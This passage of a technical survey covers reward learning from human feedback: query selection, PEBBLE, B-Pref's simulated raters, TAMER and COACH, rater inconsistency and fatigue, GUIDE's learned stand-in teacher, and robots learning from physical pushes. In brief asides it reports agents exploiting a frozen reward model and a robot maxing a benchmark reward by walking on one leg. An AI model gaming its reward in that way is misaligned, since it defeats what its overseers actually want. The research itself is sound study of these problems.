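$$H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[H(p_\theta)\right]$$

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the person's reward, which arises when the person finds the choice difficult. Subtracting the second term favors questions that the person can answer easily but whose answers the learner can't predict.

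Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical options is always an optimal choice under volume removal, even though the answer teaches the learner nothing. Every candidate predicts an even split, so the expected loss of weight is at its maximum of one half, but all the candidates lose the same share. Bıyık and colleagues conclude that the rule had worked in practice because the optimizers settled on other questions that were only locally optimal.

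Ensemble disagreement doesn't have this problem in the example, since both candidates predict a nearly even split for 4.9 against 5.1. But it relies on a handful of networks to represent all the rewards that are still plausible. If the networks share a mistake, the rule won't select the questions that would expose it.

Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal with information gain in four simulated tasks, using 100 randomly drawn reward functions. Learning was faster with information gain in all four. The simulated raters also gave fewer wrong answers to its questions than to volume removal's, and slightly fewer than to random ones. In tests with people, 15 participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated throwing robot, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. For each task, participants answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order. They found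 the information-gain questions easier in every task. In the two simulated tasks, they also saw the final behavior and preferred the result of information gain.

The same measure can be used to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for asking each question from its information gain, and prove that the learner should stop once the penalty exceeds the gain for every remaining question. Later questions can't make up for the loss because, in their model, answers overlap in what they reveal and are never more informative together than the sum of their separate gains. The designer still has to decide how many bits of information a minute of someone's time is worth.

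### PEBBLE: getting more training from each answer

A learner can also save the person's time by making better use of the answers it already has. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, kept the comparisons and reward model of Christiano and colleagues but changed how the policy learns from them. Training goes as follows:

1. The policy explores for 10,000 steps without any human feedback. Its only reward is for reaching states unlike those it has already visited.
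2. A person compares pairs of clips, and the reward model trains on all the comparisons so far.
3. The system uses the new reward model to recompute the reward of every step in its memory.
4. The policy acts, adds its new experience to the memory, and trains on random samples from the whole memory.
5. After about 20,000 steps in the walking and running tasks, the system returns to step 2.

The exploration in step 1 gives the person clips worth comparing. An untrained policy twitches at random, so a person can't easily tell which of two clips is better. Ibarz and colleagues solved this problem with expert demonstrations, which PEBBLE doesn't need. The exploration reward for a state $s$ is $\log\lVert s - s^{(k)}\rVert$, where $s^{(k)}$ is its $k$-th nearest neighbor among the stored states. A robot that keeps falling over in the same way soon gets little reward for it.

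Step 4 uses off-policy learning, in which the policy trains on its own experience and that of its earlier versions. Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, which learn from recent experience and then discard it. On-policy algorithms need far more experience, but they work better when the reward keeps changing.

A changing reward causes trouble for off-policy learning because each stored step includes the reward that the model gave it at the time. The algorithm uses these rewards to estimate the long-run value of an action:

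$$Q(s,a) \approx \hat r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$$

Here $\hat r$ is the stored reward, $s'$ is the next state and $V$ is its estimated value. Suppose an early reward model gave a robot 1 point for rolling onto its back, and after a few comparisons the new model gives it −1. The memory may still hold thousands of steps in which rolling over earned 1 point, and the policy would keep learning from them. Other steps would have rewards from other versions of the model, so the value estimates wouldn't match any single reward function. Recomputing all the stored rewards removes this inconsistency and takes some computation but no extra human answers.

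With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated rater, PEBBLE matched a policy trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. Lee and colleagues also updated Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer on-policy algorithm, but even with 2,100 comparisons it fell short of the same algorithm trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in six robot-arm tasks, but these took thousands of comparisons, and the hardest took up to 50,000. When the researchers added PEBBLE's components one at a time on Quadruped, a four-legged robot, relabeling the memory improved performance significantly, and exploring first improved it further.

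Lee and colleagues then acted as the human trainers themselves and taught Hopper a backflip with 50 comparisons, where Christiano and colleagues had used 900. The evidence for both backflips is video, so these numbers don't measure the improvement precisely, but the difference is large. Lee and colleagues also found that a two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's own reward got the maximum score while walking on one leg. They taught it to use both legs with 200 comparisons.

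### Raters who make mistakes

The simulated rater in these tests never made a mistake. The same researchers, joined by Anca Dragan, built a benchmark to see what happens with less reliable raters. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, compared six simulated raters, changing one thing at a time:

| Simulated rater | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with more true reward |
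| Stochastic | Follows the noisily rational formula with $\beta = 1$, so most errors are on close pairs |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is |
| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip is good enough |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the clips have similar rewards |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it |

The myopic rater simulates a person who mostly remembers the end of a clip. In a 50-step clip, the first step gets 0.6% of the weight of the last.

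PEBBLE did better than the on-policy method in most of the four tasks, so changing the rater didn't change the overall ranking of the two methods. But both often performed poorly with the stochastic and mistaken raters. Training the reward model on softened labels, an adjustment modeled on the earlier allowance for random answers, barely helped. On Quadruped, policies did better with a rater who could call a tie or skip a pair than with the perfect rater, who always named a winner. A forced choice between two nearly equal clips is correct, but it doesn't show how small the difference is.

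Lee and colleagues also used B-Pref to compare selection rules on Quadruped. Two uncertainty rules, ensemble disagreement and entropy, both beat random choice. A rule that picked pairs as different from each other as possible, to cover a wide range of behavior, did no better than random choice and took longer to compute. Combining it with either uncertainty rule was worse than using the uncertainty rule alone.

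The tie-calling rater called more ties when the uncertainty rules chose the questions than when they were chosen at random, yet the policies still scored higher. This seems to go against the warning about questions that are too close to call, but a simulated rater doesn't get tired or confused by them, and the learner can infer from a tie that the two rewards are similar. Bıyık and colleagues also found that an "about equal" option improved learning. A close question therefore wastes less of people's time if they can call a tie than if they have to pick a side.

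Active selection doesn't reliably beat random choice. Lee and colleagues found no benefit from selecting queries by disagreement or entropy on Walker and Cheetah, two of the simpler robots in the PEBBLE tests, and little difference when a robot arm closed a drawer or opened a window. These rules generally did better in the harder arm tasks. Results with ensembles in the two earlier Atari and robot studies were also mixed. A plausible reason is that in an easy task almost any pair of clips helps to identify the reward, so careful selection adds little. Random choice is therefore a sensible starting point and a baseline for testing other rules on the same task.

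### When to ask

Within the range that researchers have tried, the timing of the questions has mostly not mattered much. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues compared an even schedule with one that started at twice the rate and slowed down, and one that started at half the rate and sped up. All three used the same total number of questions and a perfect rater. Neither uneven schedule gave a large improvement in most tasks.

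In 2026, Kharyal and colleagues tested how much their early-heavy schedule contributed. Their method did about as well in two of three tasks with neither the schedule nor their rule for selecting clips, and using both brought small improvements. PEBBLE and two other comparison methods gained nothing from the schedule and sometimes did worse with it. All of these schedules are far less extreme than asking every question at the start, because the learner keeps receiving answers about its later behavior.

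### Ratings against comparisons

Kharyal and colleagues were mainly interested in the form of the answer. Their experiments gave every method the same number of answers, so a person had to watch twice as many clips for the methods that used comparisons as for those that used ratings.

The R4 method takes one clip from each rating class, predicts the total reward of each, and ranks the clips by these predictions. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted ranks and the person's ratings. For example, if three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1 + 0 + 1)/3$, or about 0.67. An older method, RbRL, gives each rating a fixed band of reward and pushes every clip's predicted reward toward the middle of its band, even though two clips that a person calls "good" may differ a lot.

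The table shows the true score at the end of training, averaged over five runs with simulated raters. The last column shows the best score among PEBBLE and the two other comparison methods on each task.

| Task | R4 (ratings) | RbRL (ratings) | PEBBLE (comparisons) | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 246 | 627 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 |
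| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 464 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 | 215 | 215 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 | 30 |

R4 beat all three comparison methods in every task, with half as many clips to watch. But ratings alone don't explain its success, because RbRL also learned from ratings, and it beat PEBBLE in three tasks and lost to it in the other three. How the learner interprets the ratings seems to matter at least as much as whether it learns from ratings or comparisons.

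The simulated ratings were also unusually informative. In the Walker walking task, the simulated rater initially sorted clips into 16 levels by true reward, so one rating could carry up to 4 bits, while a choice between two clips carries at most one. The study's eight human participants were less consistent, using between 4 and 12 levels and often giving different ratings to clips with similar true rewards. They didn't compare clips, so the experiment doesn't show whether R4's advantage over comparisons would hold with human raters.

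Asking people for reasons is another way to get more from each answer. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) added questions about features of the behavior to the usual comparisons. The learner needed fewer questions in simulation, and in a study of driving styles it came closer to what people wanted. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) started with demonstrations and then refined the reward with comparisons, which was more efficient than actively chosen comparisons alone. *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* (Bıyık, 2025), an overview of related work, describes systems that let people say how strongly they prefer an option, or comment in their own words. Learning from comments took almost half as much time as learning from comparisons, because people had to watch only one trajectory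 and could choose which aspect of it to correct.

### New demonstrations where the learner fails

The same saving is possible with demonstrations, which take more of an expert's time than comparisons do. A full demonstration usually includes much that the learner can already do. In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018) therefore ask for new demonstrations only of the parts that the learner gets wrong.

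The expert first gives one or two full demonstrations and marks subgoals, states that any successful attempt has to pass through. For a robot going from one room to another, the doorway is a subgoal. The learner estimates a reward with maximum-entropy IRL and then tries to reach each subgoal in turn. If reaching one takes much longer than the shortest route would, the expert demonstrates only that stretch. The learner then uses the new demonstration and its own failed attempt to update its reward, favoring the expert's behavior and discouraging the failure.

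Pan and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds and a simulated parking task with about 5,000 states. Their learner generally needed fewer demonstrated steps to reach a given level of performance than either standard IRL with fixed demonstrations or a learner whose expert repeated the whole task after each failure. The learner given repeated demonstrations did slightly better early in training in the largest grid. In the parking task, their method came close to the best possible performance with the least demonstration data. The choice of subgoals also mattered, since randomly chosen ones worked in the smallest grid but not in the next largest.

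This experiment comes closer than most to comparing fixed and continuing feedback of the same form, because both versions learn a reward from demonstrations. But Pan and colleagues gave every method the same number of training iterations. They suggest that standard IRL did worse because it had more data to fit and needed more iterations, so some of its disadvantage may come from too little training. A shortest-path program supplied the demonstrations, and people only chose the subgoals. The results therefore measure savings in demonstrated steps, but not the time people need to find subgoals and watch for failures.

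Concentrating demonstrations on the difficult parts also affects the learned reward, because maximum-entropy IRL tends to give higher rewards to states that appear more often in the demonstrations. Pan and colleagues count this as an advantage, since it draws the learner toward the doorway. But the extra doorway demonstrations reflect how often the learner failed there, and the person may not care about doorways at all. The learned reward may work well for this task but still poorly reflect what the person wants in a building with a different layout.

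## Studies of people as teachers

Unlike a simulated rater, which can apply the same standard throughout, people who teach a learner in real time may judge inconsistently because they watch it improve, react a moment late and get tired. Most studies of such teachers use evaluative feedback, often given by pressing a key. The results depend heavily on how the learner interprets a key press.

### TAMER: predicting the teacher's feedback

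TAMER assumes that the teacher has a function $H(s,a)$ in mind, which gives their feedback for taking action $a$ in state $s$. As Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe it, the learner estimates this function and takes the action with the highest predicted feedback:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat H(s,a')$$

In the simplest version, the prediction is a weighted sum of features, $\hat H(s,a) = w^\top f(s,a)$. When the teacher gives feedback $h$, the learner adjusts the weights:

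$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\left(h - w^\top f(s,a)\right) f(s,a)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small step size. If the learner predicted 0.2 and the teacher gave 1, the error is 0.8, and the predictions for similar actions go up. If the teacher gives no feedback, the learner does not update, because the teacher may not be paying attention.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards that follow an action, but TAMER considers only the feedback on the next action, because the teacher has already thought about the consequences. For example, a driving instructor praises a pupil for braking before a bend because the pupil would otherwise take the bend too fast.

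Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and 19 trained it to drive a simulated car up a hill by rocking back and forth. At least a quarter of the trainers in each task couldn't program. Knox and Stone told the Tetris trainers to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of the real experiment. By the third game, their learners cleared an average of 66 lines, while the other methods cleared five or fewer. Human teaching made learning faster in this task, but some of the other methods eventually performed better, clearing hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

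Knox and Stone suspected that $H$ was a "moving target", since teachers would probably expect more as the learner improved. They didn't test this.

### Feedback that depends on the learner's habits

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people's feedback depends on the learner's current policy. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. The workers rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to treats. The dog followed a script and did not learn from the ratings. In the first two runs it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the condition. In the third run it took the same safe detour in every condition.

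| The dog's behavior in the first two runs | Mean rating of the first step of the detour |
|---|---|
| Bad: walked straight through the green squares | 9.8 |
| Alright: took the same detour | −18.3 |
| Good: took the shortest safe route | −10.8 |

In MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment, people praised a step if the dog had behaved badly before it and punished the same step otherwise. The difference in feedback between the badly behaved dog and the other two was statistically significant, though the researchers don't state how many people took part. Earlier studies found that teachers give less feedback as training goes on, but tiredness could explain that. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation here because the experiment lasted only three short runs.

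They propose that this feedback resembles the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than what the policy usually does:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and then following the policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of that value over the actions the policy might take. When the policy always takes the same action, that action's advantage is zero, however good it is.

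Advantage only approximately matches the feedback people gave in the dog experiment. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, but people punished it at least as much as the dog that had got worse. They may have been comparing the dog with their goal for it as well as with its past behavior.

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning method, COACH, on the advantage interpretation. It has no model of the teacher and uses the feedback $f$ to change the policy directly:

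$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The numbers $\theta$ define the policy, and the gradient is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. Praise moves the policy in that direction, punishment moves it the opposite way, and silence leaves it unchanged. A standard family of reinforcement learning algorithms uses the same update with an estimated advantage in place of the feedback $f$. So if the teacher's feedback equals the advantage, the policy improves until no small change would make it better.

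Teachers won't always give feedback in that form. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can learn suboptimal behavior from three kinds of feedback, including advantages. They proved that a variant updating episode by episode converges for all three.

### When a praised step becomes routine

Suppose a dog usually stands still, which is worth 0. It could instead step toward the goal, worth 1, or sideways, worth 0.5. Its teacher rates each step by its advantage, which is how much better the step is than what the dog usually does. At first both steps are better than standing still, so each gets praise. Once the dog always steps toward the goal, that step is no better than usual, so the teacher stops commenting.

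| Step | Early labels | Labels once the forward step is routine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the goal | 5 labels of +1 | 20 labels of 0 | 0.2 |
| Sideways | 5 labels of +0.5 | None | 0.5 |

A reward model trained on all these labels, with silence counted as 0, gives the sideways step a higher score than the forward step. A policy that follows the model stops choosing the forward step, which is the best one, because the teacher stopped praising it once the dog had mastered it. With COACH, the early praise makes the forward step more likely, and the later silence changes nothing. If the dog steps sideways again, the teacher's −0.5 makes that step less likely.

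The reward model can recover from this mistake only if the teacher is still there. After three labels of −0.5, the average for the sideways step falls to 0.125 and the policy returns to the forward step. Giving more weight to recent labels speeds this up. If the model discarded all labels from before the forward step became routine, one punishment would be enough. But recency weighting wouldn't prevent the mistake, because the sideways step has no recent labels until the dog tries it again.

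TAMER ignores silence, so the original version wouldn't make this error. But weaker praise can have the same effect, as MacGlashan and colleagues showed by using TAMER on a small wheeled robot. They used many rapid rewards to train it to stay put when it saw a ball, and then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so the predicted feedback for staying fell below that for moving. With COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

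One of the researchers also taught the robot five behaviors with COACH, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned only the three simpler ones and tended to forget what it had learned earlier. Because the only trainer was an expert, this test shows that COACH can work on a real robot, but not how well it would work for other people.

Reusing old feedback can bring the problem back even in an advantage-based method. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended COACH to neural networks that learn from images. Their version, Deep COACH, stores stretches of experience that end in feedback and trains on them repeatedly. It multiplies each stored action's contribution by

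$$\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(a \mid s)}$$

This corrects for the change in how often the policy takes the action, but not for the change in the teacher's standard. If the policy took an action 20% of the time when the teacher praised it and now takes it 80% of the time, the old praise counts four times as much, even though the teacher might no longer comment on that action.

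Deep COACH learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol a room in Minecraft, with fewer than 100 pieces of feedback and 10 to 15 minutes of training. The trainers gave feedback less often as the agent improved. After training on stored experience, the agent occasionally forgot what it had learned, but it usually recovered within a few updates. The only trainers were two of the researchers.

Asking people to compare two clips side by side largely avoids the problem of a changing standard, because higher expectations lower their opinion of both clips. However, comparisons interrupt real-time teaching, and most systems in these studies need a reaction to what the learner has just done.

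### Delay

A robot that acts 30 times a second has already taken other actions by the time a person presses a key, so the learner has to estimate which action the feedback was about. TAMER spreads the credit over recent actions according to how likely each is to have prompted the response. In the hill-climbing task, each action lasted about 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that the delay was equally likely to be any length from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. An action that began 0.3 seconds before the key press and ended 0.15 seconds before it therefore gets a quarter of the credit, and the two actions before that get three eighths each.

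Assumptions about delay vary widely:

| System | Task | Assumed delay |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Simulated car | 0.2 to 0.6 seconds |
| Deep TAMER | Atari Bowling | 0.2 to 4 seconds |
| COACH | Wheeled robot | 0.2 seconds |
| Deep COACH | Minecraft | Just over 1 second |
| GUIDE | Bowling and two search games | 2 seconds for Bowling, 1 second for the others |

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) applied feedback to the widest window of earlier actions. With 15 minutes of feedback, people trained agents that often bowled better than their trainers. COACH and Deep COACH also apply feedback to earlier actions, giving less credit to older ones, so a teacher can comment on a whole sequence.

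A wide window allows for slow teachers but makes it less clear which action their feedback refers to. Arumugam and colleagues tested Deep TAMER in Minecraft with a window of 0.2 to 2 seconds. Successive pieces of feedback overlapped, so one key press could reward both a left turn and the right turn after it, and the agent got stuck turning back and forth. A designer could measure how long each person takes to respond in each task before training, since people probably take longer to judge a plan than to notice a collision.

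### How consistently people rate the same behavior

The dog experiment shows that ratings change when the learner's history changes, but ratings may also change when that history stays the same. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) showed 90 online workers 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. The workers didn't know that the last 100 clips were the same as the first 100. Half the workers rated each clip good or bad, and the other half from 0 to 10.

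| Type of rating | Same rating both times | Expected if ratings were random |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10, within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10, within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

The last column is for a hypothetical rater who picks every value equally often. People's numerical ratings were about as consistent as their good-or-bad ratings if differences of up to 2 points count as agreement, though they look unreliable if they have to match exactly. The two groups took almost the same time, about half an hour.

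The average rating shifted noticeably between the two halves for 74 of the 90 workers, and rose for 48 of them. The robot wasn't improving, so people had little reason to raise their standards, which would have lowered their ratings. Workers also differed from each other. After correction for the number of tests, a worker who gave numbers had a significantly different pattern of ratings from 84% of the others in the group, compared with 58% for workers who rated the robot good or bad.

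Yu and colleagues then trained a separate TAMER learner on each worker's ratings. Learners trained on the raw numbers did no better than those trained on good-or-bad labels. Their filter, STEADY, sorts each person's numbers into a positive and a negative group and gives more weight to ratings that clearly belong to one of them. Learners trained on the filtered numbers scored an average of 4.2 points higher than those trained on good-or-bad labels, on a scale from −50 to 14. So the numbers contained extra information, but using it required accounting for how each person used the scale.

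These figures come from one easy task. Other projects could also have people rate the same clips twice, which takes little extra effort. Comparing the two ratings shows how much of a change in the labels comes from the person and how much from the learner.

### Fatigue and disagreement

Half an hour is a long session in this field, while people who label data for language models may work for weeks. Most evidence about longer work comes from labeling text. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), three groups of five people compared responses using different rating formats. The measured quality of their labels fell by 0.08 an hour when they picked the better response, by 0.06 with a five-point scale, and by 0.03 with a format that also records hesitation. Because each group had only five people, some of this difference may come from the people rather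 than the formats.

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral or unclear. Agreement among the students fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Two of the three increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which may mean they were paying less attention. Labeling speed didn't predict agreement, so checking for people who labeled too fast wouldn't have revealed the problem.

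The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labeled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labeled it within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. The gap may not have caused the disagreement, since the longest gaps came in the later batches, when the students also had exams and deadlines. Labeling tweets also differs from watching a learner improve.

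Disagreement and error are also common in language-model data. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work that found more than 20% noise in many sets of comparisons. The Atari contractors had an error rate of 5% to 10%. If the errors are independent and favor neither side, a learner can average them out by collecting more labels.

Rater errors don't average out when they lean in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same way. Suppose rested raters prefer a careful answer to a soothing one 60% of the time, and strained raters do so 40% of the time. If three quarters of the labels come from strained raters, the careful answer wins only 45% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score the soothing one higher. More labels from the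 same mix of raters would make the 45% estimate more precise without correcting the bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to test this hypothesis but report no measurements of the effect. If they are right, continual feedback helps only when the new labels come from people working under better conditions.

### GUIDE: a stand-in for the teacher

Teachers get tired, so a system can learn to imitate their feedback and continue without them. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 50 adults who had no training in the tasks. They rated an agent by moving a mouse pointer up and down a scale while it bowled, looked for treasure in a maze, or chased an opponent in hide-and-seek. At each step, the agent's reward was the person's rating plus the game's own reward, which in the two maze games was mostly a bonus for success. Meanwhile, a neural network learned to predict the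 ratings. After 10 minutes, the person stopped and the network supplied ratings for another 10.

In the maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percentage points higher than that of the same learning algorithm without human feedback. It also beat an improved version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 points on average across all 50 people. In bowling, the methods performed about equally well. People who scored higher on a set of cognitive tests trained better agents, and those with faster reflexes did better at hide-and-seek, where a late rating is more likely to be applied to the wrong action.

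These results support the whole system more strongly than they support the stand-in. Zhang, Ji and colleagues checked the stand-in's predictions only by looking at examples from runs it hadn't trained on. They didn't compare it with a person who kept rating, or with an agent that continued on the game's reward alone after the person stopped. The stand-in is also a frozen reward model, the kind of model that new Atari agents had learned to exploit, although the game's own reward gives some protection here.

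It also assumes that the same behavior always earns the same rating. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, went back to the ratings from the 50 participants and found many nearly identical clips with very different ratings at different times. They attribute this to changing expectations, though lapses of attention could produce the same pattern. Their remedy is to compare ratings only within five-second windows. If a rating is the quality $q$ of the behavior minus the person's current standard $c$, the standard cancels:

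$$(q_1 - c) - (q_2 - c) = q_1 - q_2$$

Each window of ten ratings gives 45 comparisons, and differences of less than 5% of the rating range count as ties. A Bradley-Terry reward model learns from these comparisons. But behavior from early and late in training never appears in the same window, so the model has to infer how the two compare.

This method beat the original GUIDE in all three games when it used ratings from the 15 people who did best on the cognitive tests, but it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure game when it used ratings from all 50. Ji and Chen then had the 50 people's reward models vote on each comparison and trained a new model on the share of votes. The new model gave the best results in every game, and in the two maze games it beat a reward written by experts. Voting reduces the influence of any one careless rater, but it wouldn't remove a bias that most raters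 share.

In these experiments, agents trained for up to 50 minutes after their teachers stopped, and the teachers never rated what the agents did in that time. A safer system would periodically ask the person for a few ratings and compare them with the stand-in's predictions. If the ratings and predictions rank recent behavior differently, the stand-in needs new labels. If the rankings match but the person's ratings are lower throughout, the person's standard has probably risen.

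In *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025), a teacher suggests how to improve an action, such as "more to the left", and a model learns to give such suggestions in the teacher's place. The model's suggestions lead to actions that the teacher has never judged, so the system collects new feedback on those actions and retrains the model, much as DAgger does with an expert's labels. In simulated billiards, such suggestions sped up learning as much as good-or-bad ratings did, with about a fifth as many labels. Programs gave the feedback in all the simulated tests because using human raters for so many runs would have been impractical. A person gave feedback only in the final test, in which a walking robot learned to navigate.

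## Trials on physical robots with corrections and interventions

A robot in training usually already has a person beside it to put objects back after each attempt and stop the arm before it breaks something. Practice on hardware is also slow. The Atari agents trained for 50 million steps, and a robot arm that acts 50 times a second would need more than 11 days of nonstop motion to take that many. Celemin and colleagues point out that feedback steers the robot directly toward better behavior, which it would otherwise have to discover by trial and error.

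Corrections and interventions suit trials on physical robots better than comparisons do. A comparison of two clips shows only which was better overall. A takeover shows roughly when the policy became unacceptable, and the person's next actions show how to recover. However, the person has to be able to operate the robot.

### Learning from a push

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a coffee mug too high above a table, and someone pushes it down. Robots that work near people commonly use impedance control, which makes the arm yield to a push like a spring and then return to its planned path, so the person has to keep pushing until the task is over. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the push as evidence about the reward. The robot had planned the best path it could find under its current reward, so if someone pushes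 it off that path, the reward is probably wrong.

As in maximum-entropy IRL, the reward of a path $\xi$ is a weighted sum of its features, $\theta^\top \Phi(\xi)$. When a person pushes the arm, the robot does the following:

1. It bends its planned path $\xi_R$ in the direction of the push, spreading the change smoothly to neighboring points. The result is the corrected path $\xi_H$.
2. It moves the weights by the difference in features between the two paths.
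3. It plans a new path with the new weights and carries on with the same task.

The update in step 2, with step size $\alpha$, is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\left(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\right)$$

Ziebart's update has the same form, but it uses the expert's features instead of the corrected path's and the learner's average features instead of the planned path's. To derive their rule, Bajcsy and colleagues assume that people are noisily rational and prefer small corrections because pushing takes effort. The exact formula requires a sum over every possible path, which a robot can't compute while moving, so they approximate it near the planned path.

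Suppose the robot gives each path two scores from 0 to 1, one for its height above the table and one for how far the cup tilts. It starts with a weight of zero on height and a weight that penalizes tilt, and $\alpha$ is 1.

| | Height | Tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Corrected path | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Difference | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Old weight | 0 | −0.5 |
| New weight | −0.3 | −0.4 |

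The robot correctly learns from the push to keep the mug low. But the push also tipped the mug a little, so the robot now penalizes tilting less than before, and its next path may spill the coffee.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people and an arm with seven joints. The arm carried a cup and made one mistake per task, either tilting the cup, lifting it too high, or passing over a laptop. The researchers chose the correct behavior and showed it to the participants beforehand. Compared with impedance control, learning from pushes significantly reduced the force people used, the time they spent pushing, and the robot's distance from the correct behavior. On a seven-point scale, people rated the learning robot 5.1 for understanding what they wanted, compared with 1.7 for the robot using impedance control, but they didn't find it more predictable.

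This is good evidence that a robot should learn from pushes rather than ignore them. However, the test was easy because the relevant feature in each task was specified in advance, and the robot had to learn only its weight. The study also did not test a robot that learned from recorded demonstrations.

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, dealt with accidental changes like the tilted cup. They assume that each push is meant to correct a single feature, so the robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the example, the weight on height would still go to −0.3, but the weight on tilt would stay at −0.5 unless a later push changed it.

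With a simulated person who pushed imprecisely, this robot needed corrections at an average of 3.6 time steps, compared with 5.2 for a robot that updated every weight at once. In a study of 12 people, it learned more accurate weights than the other robot when both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong. When only the height was wrong, the overall accuracy of the weights didn't differ significantly, and the other robot learned the height preference better.

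### When no known feature explains the push

The update rule can only change the weights of features the robot has. Suppose the robot has a feature for distance from the person but none for height. A downward push that also brings the arm slightly closer to the person would teach it that people like having the arm near them. More such pushes would strengthen the mistake.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot estimate how well it can explain each correction. The robot does this by estimating the reliability $\beta$ in the noisily rational model, a parameter that designers normally fix in advance. If no setting of the weights makes the person's push look sensible, the estimate of $\beta$ falls and the robot changes its weights very little.

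To estimate $\beta$, the robot looks for the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the estimate as

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u_H\rVert^2 - \lVert u_H^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

where $u_H$ is the actual push, $u_H^*$ is the smallest sufficient one, $k$ is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and $\lambda$ is the cost of effort. Suppose the person pushes with a strength of 3. If a push of 2.8 would have had the same effect on the known features, the difference in squares is 1.16. If a push of 0.5 would have been enough, the difference is 8.75, and the robot's confidence is about 7.5 times lower. Most of the person's effort then went into changing something for which the robot has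 no feature.

A low $\beta$ can also mean that the person pushed clumsily. The robot can also fail to notice that a feature the person cares about is missing, because a robot with many features can usually find some combination that explains a single push. Bobu and colleagues expect that only a lot more human input can solve this, since a wrong explanation may fit each correction separately but eventually can't fit them all. Continuing feedback is therefore useful even before the robot has the right features, because it can reveal that they are missing.

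In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), the robot then learns the new feature by asking a person for "feature traces". To teach the robot about distance from a laptop, the person places its arm directly above the laptop and moves it steadily away. The robot needs only the assumption that the feature gets weaker along the way, not a number for each position. A trace of 20 positions therefore gives 190 ordered pairs for training. The robot adds the learned feature to its list and goes back to learning weights.

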